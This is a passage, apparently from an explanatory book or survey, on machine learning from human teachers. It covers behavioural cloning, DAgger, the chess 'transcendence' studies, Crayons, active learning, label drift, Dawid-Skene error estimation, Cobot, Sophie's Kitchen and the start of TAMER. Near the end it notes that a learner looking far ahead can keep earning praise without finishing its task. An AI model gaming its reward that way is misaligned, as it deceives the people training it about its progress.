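The clone's own mistakes now determine what the teacher has to explain. If the clone tends to drift towards the left edge of the road, the next round of data contains many examples from there. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to the length of the task, provided the teacher could recover from any single one without much loss. Samuel's checkers program, by contrast, always made the book move while it learned from the masters, so its training never included the positions its own moves would have led to.

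The researchers tested DAgger on a kart-racing video game, with a person supplying the steering. Clones trained only on the person's laps kept falling off the track, and adding more laps did not help because the laps were so similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training.

DAgger is harder for the teacher than ordinary cloning. The person has to keep saying how they would steer while the program steers, without finding out whether those corrections would have worked. The program also makes its early mistakes while in control, which is fine in a video game but not in a passenger plane.

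Other researchers tried to give clones goals. In *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, Bain and Sammut (2001) argued that a clone fails in unfamiliar situations because it contains only reactions, with no goal to guide its choice of action. They proposed learning goals separately from the actions that achieve them. In the same year, Camacho and Brazdil reported in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* that controllers built around repeated small corrections were simpler and more robust than those from other models.

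More recent theory is more favourable to plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the number of demonstrations a clone needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. The clone can learn the teacher's rule well enough that even a first mistake becomes unlikely. Their result requires, among other things, that the clone can represent the teacher's rule and that the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, which Zalar did not do, at least going by his log.

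### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Language models are first trained by behavioural cloning on an enormous scale. The text so far is the situation, the next word is the action, and the teachers are everyone who wrote the training text. The first step of RLHF, in which a model imitates answers written by contractors, is behavioural cloning too. Does the clean-up effect still work when a model learns from thousands of people at once?

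Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained language models on the move lists of games from the website Lichess, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then estimated each model's rating by having it play the chess program Stockfish at several levels. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. A player rated 1500 can expect to score roughly 95% against one rated 1000, and about 76% against one rated 1300.

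The effect depended on how the models chose their moves. A language model gives every possible move a probability, and a setting called the **temperature** determines how strongly it favours the most likely ones. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move with its given probability. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move, while 30% make one blunder and 30% another. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the right move 40% of the time. At 0.1 it does so about 90% of the time, and close to zero it almost always does, because the right move is the players' most common choice.

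In chess, the right move wins this vote with only 40% support because players make different mistakes, which splits the remaining votes. In the pole example, there was only one way to be wrong, so an operator who was right 40% of the time produced a bad clone.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a model which reproduces its teachers' mixture of moves exactly, at a temperature of 1, can't outperform the best teacher, because it plays only as well as the teachers do on average. Low temperature helps only if the teachers' errors are varied enough for the most common choice to be better than any single teacher's play. In the chess experiments, most of the gain came from a small number of positions where choosing the most common move avoided a serious mistake.

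The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers attribute this to the players' less diverse games, which left fewer differences to exploit by voting. When strong players make mistakes, they may also be more likely to make the same ones. In the extreme case, backgammon, nearly all experts slotted for 30 years, and a low-temperature clone of their games would have slotted even more reliably.

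Pooling many people's records worked for chess, although it was a bad idea for pilots. A chess move is a single choice, so the most popular move is always one that somebody played. Flying combines several controls, and a separate vote on each can produce a combination that no pilot ever used. Pooling could still disrupt long plans in chess if the majority favours one plan at move 20 and another at move 21, but the model's input includes all the earlier moves, which show which plan it has started.

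*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls voting "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a copy can surpass its teachers. In "skill selection", different teachers are good at different things, and the model learns to follow whichever of them is reliable on the question at hand. In "skill generalisation", the model combines what several teachers know to answer a question that none of them could. If one teacher knows which city a composer was born in and another knows which country the city belongs to, a model that learned from both may be able to name the country. The researchers studied all three with simulated experts who each knew part of an artificial network of facts, and found that different kinds of diversity in the training data helped. They could control exactly what each simulated expert knew, which nobody can do with the people whose writing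 real language models learn from.

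## Interactive machine learning and teachers who change their minds

In most of the cloning experiments, people finished their demonstrations before the program began to learn. In **interactive machine learning**, a person looks at what the program has learned so far, corrects it and sees the effect within seconds. Teachers can concentrate on the program's mistakes. But they also react to what they see, and people who label examples often change their minds about what the labels mean.

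### Painting corrections

Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen at Brigham Young University described this cycle in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) and built a program called Crayons around it. Crayons was for designers of software that responds to a camera, for example by following a user's hand. Such software needs a classifier that identifies the hand's pixels in an image. Writing one could take months and required knowledge of image processing that few designers had.

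With Crayons, a designer painted a few strokes in one colour over a hand in an image and a few in another colour over the background. The program built a decision tree from the painted pixels, used it to classify the whole image and displayed the result over the picture. In a typical session shown in Fails and Olsen's *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, the first tree mistook much of the hand for background, so the designer painted more of the hand. The second tree found most of the hand but also labelled some of the background as skin, and the designer corrected that too.

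Fails and Olsen wanted each new tree within three seconds, even if it had to learn from 200,000 pixels with 150 measurements each. To save time, the program considered only the middle fifth of a measurement's values when it looked for the best point to split them. This made the tree a weaker learner, but the designer could correct its mistakes so quickly that training took less time overall.

In Crayons, designers gave most labels in response to a mistake, whereas someone who labels a fixed dataset gives the same labels whatever mistakes the learner makes. Twenty images contain over a million pixels, but designers typically painted only about 100,000, because they left alone what the program already got right. DAgger later applied a similar idea to driving. The pixels painted in Crayons are not a random sample, so Angluin and Laird's guarantees for noisy labels don't apply to them. Many corrections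 fall along the edge of the hand, where a careless stroke is also most likely to cross that edge and mislabel pixels. The designer could erase a bad stroke and retrain, whereas Winston's arch program had no good way to recover from a wrong label.

Five people with brief training used Crayons on four tasks. They continued until the classifier agreed with the researchers' careful labelling on 98% of pixels.

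| What the classifier had to find | Fastest (min:sec) | Slowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3:28 | 7:00 | 5:20 |
| Paper cards on a table | 1:25 | 3:35 | 2:30 |
| Robot car on a carpet | 0:27 | 1:28 | 1:02 |
| Laser spot | 0:11 | 1:56 | 0:39 |

People who painted a little and looked at the result often finished sooner than those who painted a lot between looks. Some painted haphazardly and still succeeded, although Fails and Olsen warned that this might not always work.

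The 98% target was easier to reach for some tasks than for others. In an image of 320 by 240 pixels, 2% is 1,536 pixels. A laser spot is usually smaller than that, so a classifier that labeled every pixel as background could have passed. The researchers also measured accuracy on the same images that people were painting, which doesn't show how well the classifiers would work on new images. Fails and Olsen thought this mattered less than usual, since a designer who found a new failure could add the image and paint a correction.

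### Questions that people could not answer

Crayons let the person decide which pixels to label. In **active learning**, the learner chooses which examples to have labeled, so it can learn from fewer labels. Theorists call whoever provides the labels an **oracle**, and many of their proofs assume that the oracle is always right. Freund, Seung and colleagues noted that in most of the early work, the learner also constructed the examples.

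Eric Baum had proved that a small neural network could learn efficiently by asking about examples. Baum and Lang reported in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* that the method could also learn far more complicated functions in tests. To find the boundary between two categories, the method takes one example from each side, asks which category the point halfway between them belongs to, and keeps halving the gap. Ten correct answers narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original size.

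In 1992 Lang and Baum tried to teach a program to recognize handwritten digits by having people answer its questions. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) explain why the attempt failed in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*. An image halfway between a 5 and a 7 is a random-looking blur, and people gave very inconsistent answers when the program asked what it was. Angluin and colleagues add that this is normal, since psychology studies show that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

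Halving the gap is also very sensitive to mistakes. A wrong answer discards the half that contains the boundary, and no later answer brings it back. If each of ten answers independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. The later questions are also likely to be harder, since they are closer to the boundary. So people were least reliable on the questions that would have been most informative if an oracle had answered them.

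Asking more people wouldn't necessarily help, because there may be no correct answer. If half of them call a blur a 5 and half call it a 7, a thousand more answers will only confirm the split.

Angluin and colleagues proposed letting the teacher answer "I don't know" and letting the learner classify those cases either way. This is sensible for handwritten digits, because people don't deliberately write the blurred shapes that a teacher can't identify. Angluin and colleagues also proved that for some kinds of concept, a learner needs far more questions if the teacher gives wrong answers instead of saying "I don't know".

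A learner can also avoid impossible questions by choosing from real examples. A person may easily recognize a real digit that a program classifies with low confidence. But a program that selects examples it is uncertain about will still tend to pick ones that are ambiguous to people.

### Concept evolution

Real examples are hard to label too if the teacher hasn't yet decided what the category includes. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term **concept evolution** for the way a person's idea of a category changes as they label. Suppose someone is sorting web pages by whether they are about cats. The first few are easy, but then they reach a cat poster and a page about lions. They have to make up a rule, and it may conflict with their earlier answers.

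To find out how common this is, the researchers asked nine machine learning experts to label the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. In a talk called *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) reported that the experts gave the same label both times for 81.7% of the pages on average. That is an average of about 37 changed labels per expert.

Not all of these changes were random slips, which should go in both directions about equally often. If someone changes 18 labels from "yes" to "no" and 18 from "no" to "yes", their standard has probably stayed the same. If 30 go one way and 6 the other, it has probably moved, since chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 times. The researchers used a test of this kind and found a significant shift for six of the nine experts. The test can't show whether the experts had refined their ideas while labelling or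 had forgotten their original standard after four weeks.

The proposed solution, **structured labelling**, lets people postpone the decision. They group similar items and name each group, for example "cat posters" or "lions". They can later move a whole group to another category, merge it or split it. A second version also suggested a group for each new item and showed similar items. In a controlled experiment, people who could make groups revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently than people with ordinary categories, and they preferred the new tool.

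Labellers here make more revisions and are also more consistent, because moving a group changes all its members at once. If a group is in the wrong place, every label in it is wrong, but the group names record what the labeller decided, so another person can find the mistake and correct it in one step.

Researchers still find both changes and mistakes in people's labels. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared annotators' labels from before and after a project on techniques of social influence, such as flattery. The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average only 65% of the labels for each technique stayed the same. Labels for the vague category "liking" fell by a quarter, while those for "labeling", which has a more specific definition, rose by 46%. The researchers suggest that the work had taught annotators to distinguish overlapping techniques,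 which would make their early labels less reliable than their later ones.

Two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) judged phrasing in research papers without knowing that 80 of the items were repeats. They gave 61 and 67 of the repeats the same label as before. The first moved three items into "annoying" and four out of it, which looks like ordinary inconsistency. The second used "annoying" more often in a batch labelled on a later day, but at a steady rate within each batch, so a test within a single day would have missed the change.

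### A calendar program and its user's habits

A teacher's behaviour can also change because their circumstances do. Tom Mitchell, who had introduced version spaces, and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built CAP (Calendar Apprentice), which a secretary used from June 1991 to manage a faculty member's calendar. When the secretary entered a meeting, CAP suggested details such as its length and location. The secretary accepted or changed each suggestion, and CAP learned from the result. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, a course at MIT, Knox reserves that term for systems whose users intend to teach. That definition excludes CAP, because the secretary was only trying to keep a calendar.

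CAP learned rules that linked the kind of meeting to its usual details, and updated them overnight from recent meetings. By 1994 Mitchell and his colleagues had about five user-years of experience with it, and it had learned several thousand rules. Its accuracy fell around the start of a new term, when classes and regular meetings moved and the old rules no longer applied. Accuracy recovered as new meetings accumulated.

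Each old record was right when the secretary made it, so the averaging that cleaned up the pilots' records would do harm here by mixing last term's habits with this term's. The program has to discard old records, and it is hard to choose how soon. Suppose a professor's ten weekly meetings all change from an hour to half an hour at the start of term. A program that follows the majority of the last 100 meetings will take more than five weeks to switch to half an hour. If it uses only the last 20, it will switch in just over a week. But then a research group that accounts for one meeting in ten contributes only two examples, and one unusual meeting can spoil the rule for that group.

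CAP's suggestions could also affect its own training data. If a secretary in a hurry accepted a poor suggestion, the program recorded it as the user's preference and became more likely to repeat it. SMARTedit had the same weakness when users accepted its guesses without checking them closely.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

So far, the evidence of inconsistency has come from comparing people with themselves. When several people label the same items, researchers can also estimate how often each person is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a method for doing this to handle errors in patients' medical records. Researchers later adopted it for labels from crowds of online workers.

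Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each sort the same 100 emails, half of which are spam. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that each person is as accurate on spam as on other email. The full method estimates separate error rates for spam and other email, so it can detect when someone labels too many emails as spam. The last column of the table shows the method's final results.

| Pattern of answers | Emails | Chance that the odd one out is right |
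|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 44 | – |
| Ana disagrees with the other two | 12 | 60% |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 14 | 23% |
| Cal disagrees with the other two | 30 | 4% |

The method can start by treating the majority answer as correct. Ana then appears to be right 88% of the time, Ben 86% and Cal 70%. Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, describes the next two steps in the documentation for its Crowd-Kit software. The first uses the error rates to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, and the second uses those estimates to recalculate the error rates. The method repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

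Cal disagrees with the others most often, so Cal's vote soon counts for less. This weakens the majority when Ben and Cal outvote Ana. After many rounds, the accuracy estimates settle at 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Cal. Ana is then more likely to be right than Ben and Cal when they both disagree with her, so in this example the method always follows Ana. It gets 90% of emails right, compared with about 88% for a majority vote.

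It may seem surprising that disagreements alone contain this information. If Ana is right with probability a and Ben with probability b, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. It follows that

2 × (share of emails on which they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Ana and Ben agree on 74 emails, Ana and Cal on 58, and Ben and Cal on 56. The left-hand side is therefore 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12 for the three pairs. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels out Ben and Cal:

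(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

So 2a − 1 is 0.8, which means Ana is right 90% of the time. But 2a − 1 could also be −0.8, in which case Ana would be right only 10% of the time and the other two would also be worse than chance. The disagreements fit both solutions, so to choose between them we have to assume that people are usually right.

It also has to assume that mistakes are independent. Suppose that 20 of the 100 emails are newsletters the user wants. Ana labels everything correctly, while Ben and Cal both label the newsletters as spam but make no other mistakes. All three agree on 80 emails, and Ana disagrees with the other two on 20, so the method estimates that Ben and Cal are always right and that Ana is wrong 20% of the time.

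Agreement between labellers is evidence of accuracy only if they don't agree for some other reason. A shared habit, such as a preference among RLHF raters for longer answers, can make the least accurate labellers look the most accurate. The method also assumes that every item has a true answer, but a digit halfway between a 5 and a 7 may have none. It further assumes that each person's error rates stay the same, which isn't true of a labeller whose concept has evolved.

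### Teachers with limited patience

Even a method that estimates people's errors treats people as a source of labels. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) reviews studies of how people behave when they teach a program, and one of its headings is "Users Are People, Not Oracles". It discusses selected cases, including experiments in which people teach by reward, and doesn't claim to cover the whole field.

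Many people wanted to give more than labels. In one study, participants saw paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and could write any correction they liked. They gave about 500 pieces of feedback, such as suggesting new features and changing how much existing ones counted. Samuel's checkers program had lacked this kind of feedback from its teachers. Such feedback is not always easy to give. In another study, people could ask a text classifier why it had made a decision and then adjust the importance of individual words. Most of them improved its accuracy significantly, but all of them ran into difficulties, such as choosing among thousands of words or understanding why changing one affected seemingly unrelated messages.

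People also wanted to undo their earlier input. Amershi and colleagues tested an image classifier with and without an undo function and a history of earlier models. People performed more actions with these tools, but they trained better models in the same time. One participant compared working without them to typing without a backspace key.

The way a program asks can affect the quality of the answers. Rosenthal and Dey gave people different kinds of information when asking them to label emails and activities. Labels were most accurate when people saw enough context and the program's prediction but were not told how uncertain the program was. Showing a prediction can also lead people to accept a wrong one, as when Turvy's user Kate agreed to a bad rule, so the benefit probably depends on how often the prediction is right.

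Teaching can change the teacher. Wekinator is a program that learns to turn gestures into sounds, so that musicians can create their own instruments. Students who used it learned to notice untidy examples and give clearer ones, and some changed their goals to suit what the program could learn. A professional cellist who was training it to recognise bowing gestures found that her bowing was less precise than she had thought. These changes helped, but a student who settles for an easier goal may end up with an instrument they didn't originally want.

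Maya Cakmak and colleagues had people teach a robot by example. The robot learned faster when it chose the examples and asked about them, but people found the constant questions annoying and one-sided. They also understood less about how the robot learned, and some reported that they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. Researchers reported similar reactions to a movie recommendation system that asked its users questions. The number of labels a learner needs doesn't measure these effects on the teacher, and a teacher who has stopped paying attention may also give worse labels.

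Cakmak and colleagues then tried two compromises. In one, the robot asked questions only under certain conditions, which depended partly on how good the person's own examples were. In the other, it waited until the person said, "Do you have any questions?" With both methods, the robot learned as fast as when it asked all the time, and people enjoyed the sessions more. They preferred the second method, which let them decide when the robot could ask.

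## Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen, two agents rewarded by ordinary people

People who are tired of a robot's questions may still be willing to press a button when it does something they like. Giving a reward is easier than giving a label or a demonstration, because the teacher doesn't have to know the right answer or be able to perform the task. In 1950, Turing suggested teaching a machine by reward and punishment. Half a century later, two projects let ordinary people give the rewards. Cobot's teachers were users of an online chat room, and Sophie's were players of a game about baking a cake. The researchers logged every reward, so they could study the teachers as well as the learners.

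### A chat program with 254 teachers

LambdaMOO is a text-only online world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users move between the rooms of a mansion, talk to whoever is there and type verbs such as "hug" to act out gestures. In September 1999 a group of researchers added a program called Cobot. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, a busy public space that usually held five to twenty people. At first Cobot only responded to others. It kept statistics on who interacted with whom, and it became very popular because people could ask it about their own friendships.

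In May 2000 Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let Cobot act on its own initiative and learn from its audience what to do. Their paper, *Cobot*, lists nine possible actions. Cobot could stay silent, introduce two people to each other, comment on the mood of the room, start a conversation about sport or politics in one of four ways, or start a "roll call" in one of two ways. In this LambdaMOO word game, someone tired of a news story might announce a roll call of everyone who is tired of it, and those who agree join in.

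Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted some verbs people already used on it, such as "hug" and "spank", as weaker rewards and punishments. It applied feedback to its most recent action, and the learning algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. Feedback sometimes went to the wrong action. Cobot still answered questions, so a user who hugged it for a good answer also rewarded the last thing it had done on its own initiative.

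Cobot learned a separate policy for each user, using a separate description of the situation for each. The description covered how active the user was, how many of their usual companions were present, which kinds of verb people had been using, how busy the room was, which room Cobot was in and whether there had recently been a roll call. Each feature had a weight for each of the nine actions, and a positive weight made that action more likely. One extra feature was always on, so its weights represented what the user liked in any situation. When several users were present, Cobot chose its action from a mixture of their policies.

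The researchers had three reasons for training Cobot separately on each user's feedback. First, people have different tastes, and a single learner would have had to discover that it mattered who was in the room. Second, it would have had to track the presence or absence of about 250 people with fewer than 700 training examples a month (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006, *Cobot in LambdaMOO*). Third, the researchers expected a few enthusiasts to give far more rewards than anyone else. One person, User M, did give 594 of the 3,171 rewards and punishments. If Cobot had pooled them all, M's feedback would have made up almost a fifth of its training data and influenced its behavior even when M was away. RLHF, by contrast, usually fits one reward model to raters with different preferences.

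### What Cobot learned, and from whom

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions on its own initiative, about one every three and a half minutes. At most one in 20 drew a reward or punishment. Of the 254 people who gave at least one, 218 gave 20 or fewer and 15 gave 50 or more.

Twenty responses spread over nine actions is about two per action, too few to reveal anything but a very strong preference, so Cobot's policy stayed close to random for most users. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues add in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000) that many of these users may not have had strong or consistent preferences. The logs are not enough to separate the two explanations, because nobody asked the same user to judge the same action twice under the same conditions.

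Cobot did learn clear preferences for a few people:

| User | What Cobot learned |
|---|---|
| M | Start a roll call 99% of the time, compared with 22% if it chose at random |
| S | Comment on the mood of the room 38% of the time, compared with 11% at random |
| O | Avoid roll calls when there have been several already, or when Cobot is repeating itself |
| C | Behave differently while other people are holding roll calls |
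| B | Behave differently when people who often interact with B are present |
| P | Behave differently in Cobot's own room, where P had followed it to train it alone |

Cobot's behaviour changed noticeably when M or S came into the room and returned to a more even mixture of actions when they left. For both users, Cobot's ranking of the actions closely matched a ranking by the average reward the user had given each one. The match shows that the algorithm found the pattern in their rewards, but it is not independent evidence of what they enjoyed, because both rankings come from the same rewards.

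Like Bratko's pole balancers, User O could look inconsistent to a learner with an incomplete record. O might reward one roll call and punish the next. Cobot could learn that O disliked repetition because its description of the situation included whether it had used the same roll call before.

### When satisfied users fall silent

Researchers usually judge a reinforcement learner by whether its average reward rises. Cobot's fell, and Isbell and colleagues gave two explanations. The first is that LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and a feature they initially enjoyed could later annoy them. The researchers knew of many examples from their own time there but found the effect hard to measure.

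The second explanation is that people stop giving feedback once they are satisfied. M and S both responded less often as the months went by, although Cobot had learned to do what they rewarded. The total number of rewards and punishments fell, so they had not simply switched from rewarding Cobot to punishing it. But they may just have grown tired of training it, which would also have reduced their feedback.

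This matters because a learner that treats silence as indifference can lose a lesson when its teacher, satisfied, stops giving rewards. Suppose a learner moves its estimate of an action's value 30% of the way towards each new reward, and counts silence as a reward of zero. M rewards roll calls until the estimate is close to 1, and then stops because everything is fine. After five more roll calls the estimate is down to 0.17, and after ten it is 0.03. The learner then tries something else, and M has to start again. This did not happen to Cobot's policy for M.

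### Teaching a robot to bake a cake

Nobody could repeat the LambdaMOO experiment, because it depended on one community at one time. At the MIT Media Lab, Andrea Thomaz, Guy Hoffman and Cynthia Breazeal studied human reward under more controlled conditions, using a game called Sophie's Kitchen. Earlier systems had treated a person's rewards like any other reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* tested whether people actually give rewards the way the algorithms were designed for.

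Sophie was a simulated robot in a kitchen with a shelf, a table and an oven. To bake a cake, it had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. It could turn left or right, pick something up, put it down, or use one object on another, and it could carry only one object at a time. The task had about 10,000 possible situations, with two to seven actions available in each. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) lists one successful recipe that takes 28 actions. If the robot did something disastrous, such as putting the eggs in the oven, it received a reward of −1 and had to start again. It also received −0.04 in every situation except the finished cake, to encourage short recipes.

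The robot used **Q-learning**, a standard method that stores a number, Q, for every action in every situation. Q is an estimate of the total discounted reward that the action will lead to. After each action, the robot updates it:

new Q = old Q + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

Here 0.3 determines how far one experience moves the estimate, and 0.75 is the discount factor. Suppose every Q starts at zero and a player gives a reward of 1 when the robot adds flour to the bowl. Leaving out the small penalty, Q for that action rises to 0.3. The next time the robot carries flour to the table, the best Q in its new situation is 0.3, so Q for carrying the flour there rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, even if the player gives no reward. The robot usually chose the action with the highest Q, and picked at random when several were about equal.

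At this discount factor, a reward for the finished cake is worth only about 0.04% as much 27 steps earlier, so the robot had little to guide its first steps except the rewards it received along the way.

Players gave rewards by dragging the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, with any value between −1 and +1. They could do so at any time, and the robot waited only briefly for them after each action. They could also click on an object first to show that the message was about it. The learning algorithm ignored this information, and the researchers had included the option only to find out how people would use it.

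Eighteen people played, and all but one succeeded in teaching the robot. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, though their answers varied widely. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how well the robot baked by itself at the end.

### Rewarding the next action

The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people used them to tell the robot what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf. Leaving them there never helped with the recipe, so the researchers concluded that these players wanted the robot to pick them up. For eight players, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the one the robot had used last. Many also said in interviews they had tried to point out the next object.

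Q-learning credits these **anticipatory rewards** to the wrong action. Suppose the robot picks up the bowl and then puts it back on the shelf. A player clicks on the bowl and sends +1, meaning "pick that up again". The algorithm raises the Q-value of putting the bowl down, so the robot becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

The game may have encouraged this behaviour by letting players click on objects. Some players also said they hadn't understood what a message about an object meant to the robot, so a few of the clicks may have been experiments. We can't tell from the study how many of the ordinary rewards, which players gave without clicking on an object, were also about the future.

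### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of their session, well before the robot was behaving correctly. This counted against Thomaz and colleagues' first explanation, that the robot had earned more praise as it improved.

Praise 70% of the time would have been accurate if 70% of the robot's actions had been useful. That many useful actions would be unlikely from a robot still exploring more or less at random, but the researchers did not measure how many of its actions deserved praise.

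They suggested two possible causes. Players may have wanted to encourage the robot, and several said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on punishment because the robot did not visibly react to negative messages and punishment seemed to have no effect. In a later version of the game, players could direct a reward at the robot itself. According to a summary by MacQuarrie (2012), which gives no figures, this evened out the numbers of positive and negative rewards, a result that would support the first explanation.

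### Teachers who adapt to the learner

Players in Sophie's Kitchen sent an average of 0.77 rewards per action. This ratio rose over the first three quarters of the session, until many players were rewarding almost every action. Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline over time, based on Cobot.

In interviews, players said they had sent more messages once they realised the messages were helping. Many described the robot as learning in stages, with large, sudden improvements. This describes a Q-learner well, because it explores fairly randomly and may not show what it has learned until it fails and starts again. Players also noticed that clicking on objects made no difference, and many stopped. They had formed a reasonable picture of the algorithm by watching it. But Q-learning benefits most from early rewards, and players gave the most rewards only after they had seen that rewards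 helped.

Cobot's users and Sophie's players behaved too differently for either trend to be a general rule. Sophie's players had a single task and a payment that depended on it, and they could end the session when they were satisfied. Cobot's users were chatting with friends over five months and had no particular reason to keep training it. If the researchers' explanations are right, though, people in both settings were responding to the learner's progress as well as to its latest action.

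### Changing the robot to suit its teachers

In *Teachable robots*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) used these findings to redesign the robot and tested the changes with new players. They first gave players a separate way to offer guidance, which was to right-click the object the robot should use next. If a player clicked before the robot had chosen an action, the robot picked one that involved the object. The hint no longer raised the Q-value of the action the robot had just taken.

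With guidance, the robot learned the task in fewer actions and failed less often. MacQuarrie reports 39% fewer actions, but this figure appears to come from a test in which an expert trained 20 robots by a strict procedure. Ordinary players also got better results with guidance. Some improvement was to be expected, because a click on one of five objects can carry as much information as 2.3 yes-or-no answers. Turing had wanted an "unemotional" channel for instructions for much the same reason.

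The second change let players see when the robot needed help. Before acting, it looked for one second at the object involved in each of the actions that it rated about equally. Thomaz put this version online and compared it with one that accepted guidance but did not look around. Without the gaze, players gave 36% of their guidance when the robot had three or more equally good options. With it, they gave 48%. The share they gave when the robot had three or fewer options fell from 85% to 79%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because both include cases with exactly three options.)

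Players therefore gave more of their help when the robot was uncertain, but this may have been because they had more time to click. The robot looked at each option in turn, so it waited longer when it had more options. A fair test would need a robot that waits just as long without showing what it is considering.

With the third change, the robot still learned from negative rewards, but a reward below −0.25 also made it reverse its last action if it could, for example by turning back or putting down what it had picked up. It could not undo the use of one object on another, such as adding eggs to the bowl. In ordinary Q-learning, a negative reward makes the robot less likely to repeat an action but has no direct effect on what it does next, so a robot punished for carrying the eggs to the oven may still put them in.

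Thomaz tested this online with 97 players. The table shows the average for each version:

| | Ordinary Q-learning | With undo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 | 37% |
| Failed attempts before the first cake | 6.4 | 3.9 | 40% |
| Actions before the first cake | 209 | 165 | 21% |
| Different situations visited | 48 | 42 | 13% |
| Total actions | 256 | 224 | 12% |

The reduction in total actions could be due to chance (p = 0.095), but the others were statistically significant. Fewer failures would be particularly valuable for a physical robot, which might not survive many of them.

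### How different human reward is

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that a fixed rule determines reward from the situation and the learner's action. Isbell and colleagues concluded that LambdaMOO clearly violated this assumption, and Thomaz and colleagues argued that algorithms should change to suit human teachers. There is good evidence that people depart from the assumption, but it is less clear how much this hurts the learner.

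Ordinary Q-learning worked for 17 of the 18 players, despite their hints and surplus of praise. However, the robot also learned from its built-in penalties, and the study had no comparison group without a human teacher. We therefore can't tell how much the players contributed, or how much better they would have done by giving rewards the way the algorithm expected.

One could also defend the standard assumption by arguing that the rule is fixed but the learner doesn't see everything the rule depends on. This works for User O, whose rewards made sense once Cobot took repetition into account. It helps much less with M's silence, because Cobot couldn't observe whether M was satisfied, bored or busy talking to someone else.

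The undo experiment is the most direct evidence that the standard interpretation of reward wastes information. Both versions of the robot received the same kind of feedback, and the one that also treated punishment as a request to go back failed less often. But backing away from trouble may be a good way to explore regardless of what the teacher means by a punishment. A researcher could separate these explanations by testing whether reversing also helps when the penalties come from a program.

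All the figures for anticipatory reward, praise and rewards per action come from the same 18 people teaching one robot to bake one cake. The online experiments had more players but used an even smaller kitchen, where the robot never had more than five actions to choose from. The gains from undoing an action also depend on most actions being reversible, and Cobot could not have undone an action such as a roll call.

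Experiments with two robots support some of these findings. Thomaz had 21 people teach a physical robot, Leonardo, the names of three buttons and then get it to switch them all on. When Leonardo used gaze, nods and puzzled expressions to show what it had understood, people corrected misunderstandings sooner and worked more efficiently. Thomaz and Cakmak (2009), in *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, also found that a robot called Junior could limit errors by making its learning visible. Neither robot learned from numerical rewards in these experiments, so the results support the value of showing a teacher what the learner knows, but not the specific findings about reward.

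Anticipatory reward reappeared in work with Nexi, a humanoid robot that learned to move around in response to a person. People scold a child or a dog for what it seems about to do. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* therefore adapted a learning method called TAMER to accept feedback on intended actions as well as past ones. This lets a robot that shows its intentions learn to avoid a disaster without first causing it.

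Of these projects, only Sophie's Kitchen provides figures on the surplus of praise. The harm from such a surplus depends on how far into the future the learner counts rewards.

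## TAMER and the learner that circled for praise

The robot in Sophie's Kitchen used a discount factor of 0.75, so a reward ten steps away kept only about 6% of its value. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin built a learner that ignored later rewards altogether. When they investigated why this worked, they found that a learner that looks far ahead can keep earning praise without finishing its task.

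### Predicting the next reward

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A person watches the program act and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. From these key presses, the program builds a model that predicts how much reward the person would give for each action in each situation. It always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and adjusts the model when the person's response differs from the prediction. Like RLHF, TAMER learns a reward model, but it learns from ratings of actions rather than comparisons.

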